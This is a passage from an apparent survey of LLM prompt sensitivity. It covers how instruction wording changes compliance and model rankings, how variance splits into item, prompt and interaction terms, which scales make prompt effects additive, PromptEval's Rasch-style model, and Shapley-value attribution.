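LLM judges can also be sensitive to prompts, and *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem. To check their judge, Hua and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4o mini, which hardly changed the ARC-Challenge results. The original judge also agreed closely with human graders on every benchmark except NarrativeQA, where the graders disagreed more with each other too.

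### Models released in 2026

*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, the experiment on exact word counts, has the most detailed measurements of large commercial models from 2026. None of the experiments by Sclar, Romanou or Hua includes such a model. The thirteen models in the word-count experiment include Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6. The researchers left out two Gemini models whose saved outputs were faulty, so the averages below cover eleven models, including older ones such as GPT-4o mini.

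The 20.5-point gap mentioned earlier was between "Answer using exactly N words", which 49.5% of outputs satisfied, and "Avoid using any number of words other than N". In a further comparison, the researchers reran the "exactly N words" instruction and got 49.2% compliance, while "Use no word count except N" got 18.7%. The two runs of the same instruction differed by only 0.3 points, so random variation between runs can't explain gaps this large.

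The change also affected the newest models' rankings. Claude Opus 4.8 came first under the plain instruction, but under "Use no word count except N" it came fifth and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. Among pairs of models with a clear order under both wordings, 24.1% swapped places.

The scoring objection is weaker here, since a nine-word answer doesn't satisfy a request for eight words, whoever is judging. It still matters because the software counted every visible word, including headings and introductory phrases. A model could write an eight-word answer and fail because it added an introduction.

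Models may also have misunderstood some of these instructions, which are awkward. But compliance with "Your answer should have no length other than N words" was 12.2 points lower than with the plain instruction, even though five human annotators all agreed that it requires exactly N words.

Smaller experiments in the same paper used six models, including two released in 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small. When the task was to include a keyword exactly once, compliance fell from 77.4% under the plain wording to 44.3% under the "avoid" wording, though Claude Sonnet went slightly against this trend. When the task allowed any length from 8 to 12 words, average compliance fell by only 8.8 points, but the gap between the best and worst wording ranged from 1.3 points for Claude Sonnet to 24.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5.

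The direction of the effect also depended on the task. When models had to produce JSON with specified fields and no other text, the "avoid" wording led to the highest compliance, 20.6% compared with 13.1% for the plain wording. Most outputs failed because the software couldn't parse them, so the scoring objection applies strongly to this result.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) compared three frontier models with a rule engine made by their own company, Aethis, on nine legal tasks. They attribute most of GPT-5.4's larger deficits to the format of the prompt. In a separate test on insurance rules, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, although the prompt, the test software and the model's listed name stayed the same. Researchers comparing two prompts on a commercial model should therefore run them at about the same time, because a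 silent update could look like an effect of the wording.

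## Does the effect of an instruction change from one input to the next?

To tell whether an instruction's effect changes from one input to the next, researchers have to look at which items changed and in which direction. Prompt sensitivity alone doesn't show whether the effect varies in this way.

### Two instructions and four items

Suppose a model answers four items under instruction A and again under instruction B. The table shows two possible sets of results, where 1 is a correct answer and 0 a wrong one.

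| | Uniform case, A | Uniform case, B | Crossover case, A | Crossover case, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Item 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

In both cases, the model gets each item right under one instruction and wrong under the other. Each item therefore has an average score of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a measure of sensitivity based on variance within items gives the same result for both.

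In the uniform case, switching from A to B lowers every score by 1, so all of the variance is a main effect of the instruction. In the crossover case, the same switch lowers two scores and raises the other two. A and B therefore have the same accuracy, the main effect is zero, and all of the variance is interaction. A developer should use A in the uniform case. In the crossover case neither instruction is better overall, but a system that could recognise the two kinds of item and choose the instruction for each would get all four right.

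Real results usually fall between these extremes. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 items right under instruction A but wrong under B, and scores the same under both on the other 90. Accuracy is then 10 points higher under A, and the average variance within items is 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025. The main effect contributes (0.10/2)² = 0.0025, or a tenth of that variance. The other nine tenths are interaction, because the choice of instruction matters for 10 items and not for the other 90. With right-or-wrong scoring, the main effect can be a small share of the variance even when the gap in accuracy is large.

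### Separating interaction from noise

In a crossed design, researchers try every prompt version on every item. They can then split each score into five terms:

score = mean + item + prompt + item-by-prompt + noise

The item term is an item's average score minus the overall mean, so it is high for easy items. The prompt term is a prompt's average score minus the overall mean. The item-by-prompt term is what remains of the average score for one item under one prompt after subtracting the overall mean, the item term and the prompt term. For item 1 under instruction A, it is 1 − 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0 in the uniform case and 1 − 0.5 − 0 − 0 = 0.5 in the crossover case. Noise is the difference between the score on a single run and the average score over many runs of the same item and prompt.

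Psychologists developed this kind of analysis, called generalizability theory, for tests in which several raters score the same people. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies it to language models and adds terms for the choice of model and for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens.

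A nested analysis has fewer terms:

score = mean + item + prompt within item

A nested variance split, such as the one in Brittlebench, merges the prompt, item-by-prompt and noise terms into a single "prompt within item" term. The uniform and crossover cases therefore give the same result, with all of the variance in that term. Researchers have no alternative when they reword each question separately, because the third version of one question then has nothing in common with the third version of another, and there is no prompt main effect to estimate.

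Even a crossed design can't separate interaction from noise if each instruction is run only once on each item. Suppose a model answers at random, with a 50% chance of being right on every item under either instruction. The instructions and items don't interact, but 93% of four-item tables from single runs would show an apparent interaction. Repeating the runs makes the difference visible. In ten runs of a true crossover case, the model would succeed with instruction A every time on item 1 and never on item 3, whereas a model that guesses would usually succeed between three and seven times on each.

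Another option is to set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks its most probable token and gives nearly the same answer each time. Messing warns that this precision is only apparent. The model may have given two answers nearly equal probability, and the fixed output hides that. Reading the answer probabilities avoids the problem, if the model's provider makes them available.

Separating these terms also shows how much a larger test set helps. For one model at a fixed temperature, and leaving out the temperature interactions, Messing's formula for the error in an average score becomes:

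error variance = item/N + prompt/V + item-by-prompt/(N × V) + noise/(N × V × R)

Each name stands for the variance of that term, and N, V and R are the numbers of items, prompt versions and runs. In the example of the 10-point gap, with one prompt and 1,000 items, the interaction adds an error of about 0.5 points to the measured accuracy, because it averages out over items. The prompt main effect adds 5 points, and using more items doesn't reduce that. For a user who submits a single case, the interaction has the larger effect, about 15 points compared with 5 for the main effect.

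A pilot experiment is small compared with most evaluations. Messing recommends at least 30 items, three wordings and five runs of each combination, which makes at least 450 calls to the model.

### Interactions among the parts of a prompt

Two factorial experiments have tested whether prompt choices interact. Both mainly analyse accuracy averaged over a test set, so their interaction figures don't measure whether an instruction's effect changes with the input. Both do contain some evidence on that question, though.

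The experiment by Weber and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest because its LLaMA and Alpaca models are much weaker than current ones. The researchers tested every set-up on the same 600 items from ANLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy ranged from below chance to 67% for the large models. Instruction quality had the largest main effect at every model size and interacted with many other choices. The number of worked examples and the balance of labels among them had few or no interactions.

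The main effect is large partly because Weber and colleagues compared extremes. They first tried fifteen instructions with the same meaning, then used the two best and the two worst as the levels of "instruction quality".

The preliminary test of the fifteen instructions also gives some evidence about individual items. The researchers found two groups of high-accuracy instructions that led to very different predictions. This resembles the crossover case, where accuracy is similar but the answers to particular items differ. Some of the disagreement is noise because the worked examples were drawn at random, but noise alone wouldn't produce distinct groups.

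*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* tested every combination of three output formats (free-form, JSON and XML), three personas and three levels of urgency. Each of the 27 prompts was run once on each of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval+, with five OpenAI models. For GPT-4o-mini, all eight prompts that combined a format, a persona and an urgent framing scored below the additive prediction, by 7.6 points on average. GPT-4o fell short by 4.2 points on average, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini slightly exceeded the prediction. o3-mini was excluded from this analysis because its score with the bare prompt was unusually low.

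In the largest shortfall, GPT-4o-mini scored 73.2% when asked for JSON as an expert under moderate urgency, 12.2 points below the additive prediction of 85.4%. The prediction was high because JSON and moderate urgency each raised accuracy when added alone, and the additive method sums those gains. The combined prompt hardly lowered accuracy compared with the bare prompt, which scored 73.8%.

These shortfalls also depend heavily on the bare prompt's score, because the additive prediction subtracts it twice from the sum of the three single-constraint scores. If the bare prompt had passed six more problems, the average shortfall for GPT-4o-mini would have been 0.3 points instead of 7.6.

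The paper also gives average scores for each format, persona and urgency level, which provide a steadier starting point. Adding up their effects predicts 74.9% for the JSON, expert and moderate-urgency prompt, only 1.7 points above the actual score. Across the eight combined prompts, the average shortfall is 0.8 points. The bare prompt scored 3.4 points below its additive prediction, and because its score counts twice, this accounts for nearly 7 of the 7.6 points. GPT-4o-mini's results are therefore better evidence of an unusually weak bare prompt than of constraints harming each other.

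There is better evidence that the effect of a prompt depends on the problem. Extreme urgency alone scored 82.9%, while the combined prompt scored 73.2%. The reported odds ratio implies that 22 problems passed only with the urgent prompt and 6 passed only with the combined one. When the researchers added the expert persona and moderate urgency to a JSON prompt, 18 problems went from passing to failing and 8 went from failing to passing. Since results changed in both directions, one prompt being worse doesn't fully explain the changes. But with only one run per problem, we can't tell how many of them would recur.

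### How large is the item-by-prompt component?

Messing's experiments come closest to the design described above, because they cross items with wordings and repeat every run. In the safety experiment, the items were 141 responses by four recent models to hazardous requests from the AILuminate benchmark. Three other models classified each response as safe or unsafe. Messing used five wordings of the judging instruction, three temperatures and eight runs of each combination, for a total of 50,760 calls. In the second experiment, three models answered 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last row of the table comes from subtraction.

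| Share of total variance | Safety judgments | MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 18% | 43% |
| Item-by-model (item-by-judge for safety) | 44% | 21% |
| Residual | 28% | 20% |
| Prompt wording | 4% | under 1% |
| Everything else | about 6% | about 15% |

The safety judges mostly agreed that the overall rate of safe responses was 94%, but disagreed about which responses were unsafe. Most verdicts were unanimous, and the disagreement came from borderline cases, such as refusals that may not have been adequate. Stronger judges didn't solve the problem, since the item-by-judge component was 60.6% when Messing repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 23.8% for the original judges in the same comparison.

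The table also limits how large the item-by-prompt component can be. On MMLU, it can't exceed the 15% left over. For the safety judgments, the limit is about 10%, even if the figure for prompt wording already includes it. But these limits apply only to effects that the models share. If one judge alone becomes stricter about self-harm under one wording, that is an interaction between item, prompt and judge, which Messing's model puts in the residual along with the noise. For a developer who uses a single model, such effects matter too, so the relevant figure could be higher.

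Prompt wording can also matter even when its share of the variance is under 1%. If accuracy on the MMLU questions were 80%, the total variance would be 0.16, and 0.5% of that corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.8 points between wordings. That difference could easily reverse the ranking of two closely matched models. Messing also found that wording had small effects on two of the three models, so its effect depends somewhat on the model, which the average doesn't show.

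In another experiment, three judges rated 150 items for political ideology on a five-point scale. The interaction between item and judge accounted for about 13% of the variance, and prompt wording accounted for about 0.5%.

Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, gives clearer evidence that wording affects some inputs more than others. Lin had eleven open models, with up to 21 billion parameters, estimate how 189 interviewed people would score on a depression questionnaire. The variance analysis crossed the models with five wordings, three answer formats and two versions of the transcript, one without the interviewer, giving 330 automated raters for each interview. Lin computed the scores from the models' answer probabilities, which avoided noise from sampling answers.

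The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in scores, and stable differences between participants explained only 10.5%. The interaction between model and answer format explained another 15.8%, and the interaction between participant and model explained 8.1%. All components involving the participant totaled 31%. Subtracting the 10.5% and 8.1% leaves about 12% for the participant's interactions with wording, format and transcript version, including three-way and higher ones, so the interaction between participant and wording explained at most about 12%. A repeat with 86 new interviews gave similar figures for participants (13.0%) and models (26.2%).

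Lin also separated how many people a rater flags in screening from whom it flags. Normally, a rater flagged anyone with a score of 10 or more. In the second analysis, every rater had to select the same number of people, choosing those it scored highest. Adding the same amount to everyone's score can change who is flagged at the threshold, but not who is selected in the second analysis.

Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", altered a median of 20% of decisions at the threshold and 21% when the raters selected equal numbers. Asking the model to answer as an experienced psychiatrist, instead of completing the questionnaire on the participant's behalf, altered 7% and 8%. The percentages didn't fall when the numbers were equal, so each change moved some participants past others rather than simply raising or lowering all scores. This is direct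 evidence of an item-by-prompt interaction, and random variation in the answers can't explain it because no sampling was involved.

In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 153 undergraduate psychology essays from three British universities. Each model used 27 prompts, one for each combination of three levels of detail in the marking criteria, three kinds of information about the distribution of marks and three scoring strategies.

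The researchers first calculated the average error of each prompt's marks relative to the human marks. For Gemini, the level of detail in the criteria explained 57% of the variance in these errors. For GPT-5.4, scoring strategy explained 35%. For Claude, strategy explained 32% and distribution information 24%. Interactions between the three prompt choices weren't significant, but with only 27 averages per model, the test could easily have missed them.

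When Corsi and colleagues analysed marks for individual essays instead, the effect of the prompt shrank to 2.0% for Gemini, 1.2% for Claude and 0.4% for GPT-5.4. These figures are partial eta squared, which is the variation due to an effect divided by the sum of that variation and an error term. When the same essays are marked under every prompt, the error term is usually the essay-by-prompt interaction plus noise. If so, interaction and noise would make up 98% of the variation in the denominator for Gemini. But the researchers say the figures are low because essay quality dominates, which makes sense only if the denominator also includes differences between essays. We therefore can't tell from these figures how large the interaction is.

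A comparison between two universities is weak evidence that an instruction's effect depends on the input. At one university, the most accurate marks came from Gemini with the full criteria, information about typical marks, a warning that models tend to compress scores, and direct scoring. At the other, the least accurate marks came from Gemini with almost the same prompt, but without the warning. Each university supplied only about 50 essays, and the researchers picked the best and worst of many combinations, so chance may explain some of this reversal.

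Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, used a crossed design for a harder task. They had sixteen models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with estimates of how much each teacher improved pupils' test results. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. The rest came from the lessons and rubric items, their interactions with the models and prompts, and noise. Hardy and Kim state that their design can't separate the highest-order interaction from noise.

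### Why the shares differ so much

One reason is that a component's share depends on what else the researchers varied. Lin included models with as few as 1.2 billion parameters, which makes a large model component likely. The model component was 2.8 times as large as the participant component in the full analysis, and between 1.9 and 6.3 times as large when one developer's models were left out at a time. If Lin had used eleven similar models, prompt wording might look more important even with the same effect on each model.

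It also matters whether a task has one correct answer. An MMLU question does, and a model that knows the answer will usually choose it under any reasonable wording, so most of the variance comes from which questions are hard and which models know which answers. Safety and depression ratings have no single correct answer, so each model in effect sets its own threshold. Messing suggests that this explains why item differences dominate on MMLU and disagreement between judges dominates on safety, but notes that establishing the pattern would take evidence from more tasks. The safety figure also depends on the measurement scale, because so few responses were unsafe. The item-by-judge share rises from 44% to 87% when measured in log-odds.

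The prompts differed even more than the tasks. Messing used paraphrases written by Claude Opus 4.6 that kept the same task and output format, and describes the resulting estimates as a lower bound on prompt sensitivity. One of Lin's prompts tells the model to treat any symptom not discussed in the interview as absent. This lowered the share of people flagged by a median of 27 points, but it changes the rating policy, so it doesn't test wording alone. Corsi and colleagues gave some prompts a full set of marking criteria and others none. A model should respond to that difference because the criteria are relevant information, so a large prompt effect in their experiment doesn't mean the same thing as a large effect of paraphrasing.

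Finally, some shares of variance describe averages and others describe individual answers. Criteria detail explained 57% of the variance between Gemini's average errors but only 1.5% of the variance for single essays. The prompt main effects have a much larger share in the first analysis because averaging over 153 essays removes most of the variation between essays and most of the essay-by-prompt interaction. A university choosing one prompt for a whole cohort needs the analysis of averages, but a student who wants to know whether another prompt would have changed their mark needs the essay-by-prompt component.

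## When do prompt effects add up, and on which scale?

Two edits to a prompt can add up exactly on one output scale and interact strongly on another. Suppose edits A and B each add 2 to the log-odds of an answer, whether or not the other edit is present. The table gives the probability of the answer from three starting points.

| Log-odds before the edits | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction in probability | Interaction in log-odds |
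|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.500 | +0.28 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.28 | 0 |

The interactions in probability come from the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds into probabilities. Its slope is p(1−p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.018 when p is 0.018. When the log-odds start at −4, edit A alone raises the probability by 0.10. If B is already present, the log-odds are on a steeper part of the curve, and A raises the probability by 0.38. When the log-odds start at 0, A raises the probability by 0.38 alone but by only 0.10 after B, because the probability is then close to 1.

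Conversely, probabilities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 have no interaction, but in log-odds the same four cells have an interaction of +0.50. Some researchers use a third scale, the logarithm of the probability. On that scale the interaction is −0.46 in the top and bottom rows of the table and −0.87 in the middle row, where the interaction is zero on the other two scales.

The right scale depends on the question. Suppose the answer in the top row is an error. A developer who knows that each edit alone raises the error rate from 2% to 12% might expect about 22% with both, but would get 50%. This interaction matters to the developer even though it disappears in log-odds. A researcher who wants to know whether two edits act separately inside the model has more reason to use log-odds, because the limits at 0% and 100% don't distort them.

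Switching to log-odds can also make interactions look larger. It nearly doubled the item-by-judge share in Messing's safety experiment, and Messing warns that the probability-scale shares don't apply to tests with a different rate of safe responses.

### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

An interaction is removable if some strictly increasing transformation of the output makes the effects add up. Such a transformation can stretch or shrink a difference, but it can't reverse its sign or make a zero difference non-zero. In a two-by-two table, the interaction is therefore removable only if changing each part of the prompt moves the output in the same direction at both settings of the other part, or leaves it unchanged at both. This condition is also sufficient.

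The review table fails this test because changing the question has opposite effects on the two reviews. The missing-colon example also fails, because the missing colon affected only one of the two questions. No choice of scale makes either table additive.

Both parts need checking, because a change can help everywhere and still have an interaction that no rescaling removes. Suppose a new instruction raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.7 on one item and from 0.3 to 0.8 on another. It helps on both but changes which item is easier. In Lin's depression ratings, changes to the prompt also moved some participants past others in the ranking.

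A rescaling also has to work for all items at once. For example, either of two edits alone might raise a probability from 0.2 to 0.4 on each of two items, while both edits together raise it to 0.6 on one item and 0.8 on the other. A rescaling could make the effects additive on either item alone, but to do so on both, it would have to assign the same value to 0.6 and 0.8.

A removable interaction may reflect only the choice of scale, but if an interaction is neither removable nor noise, the effect of one part of the prompt depends on the other whichever scale is used.

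### What scoring answers as right or wrong adds

Right-or-wrong scoring can create interactions. Suppose a model always picks the likelier of two answers, so it is right whenever the log-odds of the correct answer are above 0. Edits A and B again each add 2 to these log-odds.

| Log-odds before the edits | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
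| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The edits are perfectly additive in log-odds in all three rows. Yet they seem to do nothing in the top row, to work only as a pair in the middle row, and to make each other redundant in the bottom row.

Rescaling the scores afterwards can't recover this, because the scoring has merged many different log-odds into two values. Replacing 0 and 1 with any other two numbers leaves the interactions in place. Single right-or-wrong answers therefore aren't enough to distinguish an interaction inside the model from one that the threshold created, unless we make further assumptions. But if an edit corrects some answers and makes others wrong, then, noise aside, it can't have added the same amount to the log-odds of the correct answer on every item.

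Averaging over items can then hide interactions. Suppose a test set has one item that starts at log-odds of −4 and one that starts at 0, each edit adds 2 to both, and the model samples its answers. Expected accuracy is 25.9% with neither edit, 50% with either one and 74.1% with both. The edits look exactly additive in accuracy because the two items' interactions, +0.28 and −0.28, cancel. Converting the three accuracies to log-odds gives a gain of 1.05 per edit, about half the true gain of 2.

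### Why small changes might add up

A smooth function looks like a straight line over a short enough distance, and on a straight line effects add up. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, apply this idea to language models. They treat the log-probability of the next token as a smooth function of the hidden state, which is the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the network. If an edit shifts the hidden state by Δh, then

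change in log-probability = gradient · Δh + remainder

where the gradient gives the slope in each direction and the remainder grows with the square of the shift.

Suppose edit A shifts the hidden state by a, edit B shifts it by b, and both together shift it by a + b. Their effects then add in the first-order term. The interaction appears only in the remainder, whose leading part contains the product of a and b, so halving both shifts would roughly halve each effect but cut the interaction to about a quarter. This gives us reason to expect additivity from weak edits, but not from strong ones such as an instruction that reverses the task.

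Liu and Chu used the equation to put a bound on prompt sensitivity, so they didn't test that prediction. Ordinary edits may also be too large for the linear approximation, which they acknowledge may introduce errors. In their measurements of Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones.

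In another analysis, they regressed the next token's logit on the template and the question, using 12 templates and 500 questions per dataset. The template explained more of the variation than the question did in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. They describe no interaction term in this regression, so it doesn't show whether template and question effects add up. Raw logits can also mislead, because a template that raises every token's logit by the same amount leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Log-odds between two answers avoid this problem because a shift common to both cancels out.

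Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, tested directly whether the effects of two prompt changes add up. They took fixed prompt-response pairs from Tulu 3, an instruction dataset, and computed the log-probability that each of 552 models assigns to each response under four versions of the prompt: the original, the original followed by "Let's think step by step.", the original written twice, and the repeated prompt followed by the same phrase. The probability of a whole response is usually tiny, so its log-probability is almost the same as its log-odds.

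For each model, the researchers added the shifts from the two separate changes and compared the sum with the shift from the combined change. The median error was 6.2% of the distance between the model's new position and the average position of all models under the original prompt. That distance includes the large differences that already existed between models, so the error is probably more than 6% of the shift itself.

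They also compared the sum and the combined change across models. The correlation was 0.987 for the average shift in log-probability, and between 0.837 and 0.923 for changes in score on five benchmarks, with 485 models. These correlations are high, but they don't show that the two quantities are equal, because they would be just as high if the combined change were always half the sum.

The experiment also allows each change to have a different effect on each prompt in the dataset. The effects of two changes on the same input roughly add up, which is compatible with any amount of interaction between a change and the input. Oyama and colleagues tested only this pair of changes, and they note that additivity would follow if the changes were small enough for a linear approximation.

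### Evidence from irrelevant cues

The strongest evidence for additivity comes from Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*. They measured how a model's answer to a fixed question depends on surrounding text that has nothing to do with it. Each prompt was a template with between 10 and 20 slots, and each slot held one of several text fragments, called cues. There were four kinds of cue:

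- the animals in a list of ten, drawn from a pool of 200
- the choice among ten paraphrases for each sentence of a 20-sentence story about a walk
- the typos in each sentence of the same story
- the values in a block of request metadata, such as a region or a time stamp

Each prompt ended with one of three questions with two possible answers. The model had to choose between the numbers 5 and 7, judge whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones, or state whether it is conscious. For each combination of model, cue type and question, the researchers ran 12,000 random prompts and read the log-odds of the two answers from the logits. They then fitted this model:

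log-odds = constant + effect of the cue in slot 1 + … + effect of the cue in the last slot

The measure of fit was held-out R², the share of the variation in log-odds that the fitted model predicts on prompts left out of the fitting. Across 16 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first, the median R² was about 0.75. 90% of the values lay between 0.54 and 0.93, and the full range was roughly 0.3 to 0.99.

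So in a typical case the additive model left a quarter of the variation unexplained. None of that is sampling noise, because the log-odds were computed directly from the logits. Some of it may be error in estimating the effects, since the animal lists alone have 2,000 effects to estimate (200 animals in ten positions). The rest must be interaction between cues.

#### How much of the variation is interaction?

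Boix-Adsera and Tessler avoided the estimation error in a smaller experiment. They gave each of ten slots two possible animals, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lists, and measured every one. This let them split the variance of the log-odds exactly into main effects, interactions between two slots, interactions among three, and so on. They repeated this with 16 random draws of animals.

For Qwen2.5-7B, main effects accounted for 87.3% of the variance on average, pairs for 9.5%, and all larger sets for the remaining 3.2%. Main effects and pairs together accounted for 96.8%, compared with 95.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Results were similar for lists of 12 and 14 animals and for ten sentences that each had one paraphrase. The same calculation on the review table would assign 0% to main effects and 100% to the pair.

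Even with a share as high as 87.3%, the prediction for a particular prompt can be poor. In the first row of this section's opening table, main effects account for about 86% of the variance in probability. Yet adding the separate effects of A and B gives a prediction of 0.22 for the prompt with both edits, but the true value is 0.50. The variance share is an average over all combinations, and the error can be concentrated in a few of them.

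#### Does the surrounding wording change the cue effects?

Boix-Adsera and Tessler also reworded the sentence around the animal list in fifteen ways and ran the same 1,000 lists under each version, including the original. Rewording shifted the log-odds a good deal, but by roughly the same amount for every list. Plots of the log-odds against the summed effects of the animals were nearly parallel lines, with slopes from 0.44 to 0.46 for Qwen and from 0.44 to 0.48 for Llama. They conclude that rewording changes only the constant in the additive model, not the cue effects.

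This is the opposite of what happens when an instruction selects a new mapping, and it's useful evidence that some wording effects are simple shifts. Still, one slope per wording is a coarse check, because the slopes would also agree if a rewording strengthened some animals' effects and weakened others' by amounts that balanced out.

#### How far the result extends

The cues contained no instructions about what to answer and no information relevant to the question. A list of animals can't change the meaning of "Do you prefer the number 5 or the number 7?", so there was no task-related reason for the cues to interact. But the correct answer usually does depend on the combination of an instruction and an input. The researchers also fitted each question separately, so their results don't show whether a cue has the same effect on different questions, which is the most important comparison for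 instructions and inputs.

All the questions had two possible answers, which makes the log-odds easy to define. With three answers, effects can add up exactly in the logits and still interact in the log-odds of one answer against the rest. Suppose answers X, Y and Z start with equal logits, one edit adds 2 to the logit of Y, and another adds 2 to the logit of Z. Either edit alone lowers the log-odds of X against the other two by 1.43. Both together lower them by 2.00, which is less than the 2.87 obtained by adding the separate effects.

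Boix-Adsera and Tessler fitted the additive model to lists in which no animal appeared twice, and its predictions were generally less accurate for lists that allowed repeats. A second "dog" may not have the same effect as a first "dog" in the same position. Real prompts often repeat a request, so effects measured from single mentions may not apply to them.

### PromptEval's additive model

Some evaluation methods assume that prompts and items add up in log-odds. One of them is PromptEval, which Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, designed to estimate how a model's accuracy varies over a hundred or more templates without running every template on every item. It runs a small, balanced sample of template-item pairs, fits a statistical model to the results and uses that model to fill in the missing ones. The model is

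log-odds of a correct answer = template term − item term

The template term is high for templates that work well, and the item term is high for difficult items. Psychologists use the same equation, the Rasch model, to analyse exams, with test-takers in place of templates.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested four versions of the equation above, which differ in how they estimate the template term. The simplest fits a separate number for each template. The others compute the term from features of the template's text: a list of formatting details such as colons and line breaks, a general-purpose numerical representation, or a representation trained on earlier evaluation results. These features help when data are scarce, but they don't let a template's effect depend on the item. The paper starts from a more general formula that would allow this, but its experiments use only additive versions.

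#### What the model can't represent

In PromptEval's model, a template with a higher term than another has a higher probability of success on every item. Because the model's curve is S-shaped, switching to the template with the higher term can raise the probability more on some items than on others, but it can't lower it on any. In the crossover case from the previous section, where each instruction succeeds on a different half of the items, the best-fitting version of the model predicts 0.5 in all eight cells. This matches both instructions' average accuracy but gives no information about individual items.

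This limitation matters less for estimating a template's overall accuracy, which is PromptEval's purpose, because opposite errors on different items can cancel in the average. In tests on three benchmark collections, every variant of PromptEval estimated the distribution of accuracies better than averaging the sampled results for each template. With 200 evaluations, about 1% of the full number, most variants estimated the median template's accuracy well, but the best and worst templates were harder to estimate.

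Success at that task isn't evidence that templates and items don't interact. The proof that PromptEval's estimates converge to the true distribution assumes the additive model is correct, and the experiments measured errors in the distribution of accuracies, not in predictions for individual items. Using the fitted model to choose a template for each item would give the same template every time.

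The paper's data show that template effects vary between subjects. Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models with 100 templates on the 57 subjects of MMLU. For most models, the gap between the best and worst template averaged around 10 points within a subject. The gap was much smaller when each template's scores were averaged over subjects, as happens when different templates do well in different subjects.

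They also measured how similar the template rankings were across subjects, using Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. The highest value was 0.45, for Gemma-7B-it. Some of the disagreement may be chance, since many templates have similar accuracies. But if every template had one fixed effect, as in the additive model, the rankings would agree much more closely wherever the effects were large. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted PromptEval to each subject separately, so a template's term can differ between subjects. Within a subject, PromptEval still assumes that the same template is best for every question.

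## What does an additive attribution lose when effects interact?

Researchers can check the predictions of an additive model such as PromptEval's against results that weren't used to fit it. But an additive attribution of a single answer doesn't reveal whether the parts interact. The method divides any interaction among the parts, so the numbers sum to the change in output either way. Calculating the Shapley value for just two parts shows exactly what information is lost.

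### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in the early 1950s to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. For a prompt, the players are its parts and the payoff is the change in output. For any set S of parts, let v(S) be the model's output when the parts in S are present and a baseline stands in for the others. Researchers call v a game. In a prompt with n parts, the Shapley value of part i is

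φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. The formula therefore gives i's average contribution over all orders of adding the parts.

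Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, list four properties that only the Shapley value has together:

- **Efficiency:** the values sum to the output with all parts present minus the output with none.
- **Dummy:** a part that never changes the output gets 0.
- **Symmetry:** two parts that contribute the same amount to every set get the same value.
- **Linearity:** if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

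Other sets of axioms lead to the same rule. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) keeps efficiency and symmetry but replaces the other two axioms with monotonicity. Monotonicity means that if a part contributes at least as much to every set in one model as in another, its value is at least as high in the first model.

Chen and colleagues also explain why scoring each word alone isn't enough. A film review in their data contains the sentence "It is not heartwarming or entertaining." The word "not" has no sentiment of its own, so alone it would score about 0, although it reverses the meaning of the sentence. The Shapley value gives "not" some credit because it also measures the word's effect when "heartwarming" is present. The Shapley value therefore includes interactions, but it combines them with separate effects in a single number.

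### Two parts, four outputs

An instruction and an input can arrive in only two orders, so the formula becomes

φ(instruction) = ½ [v(instruction) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(input)]

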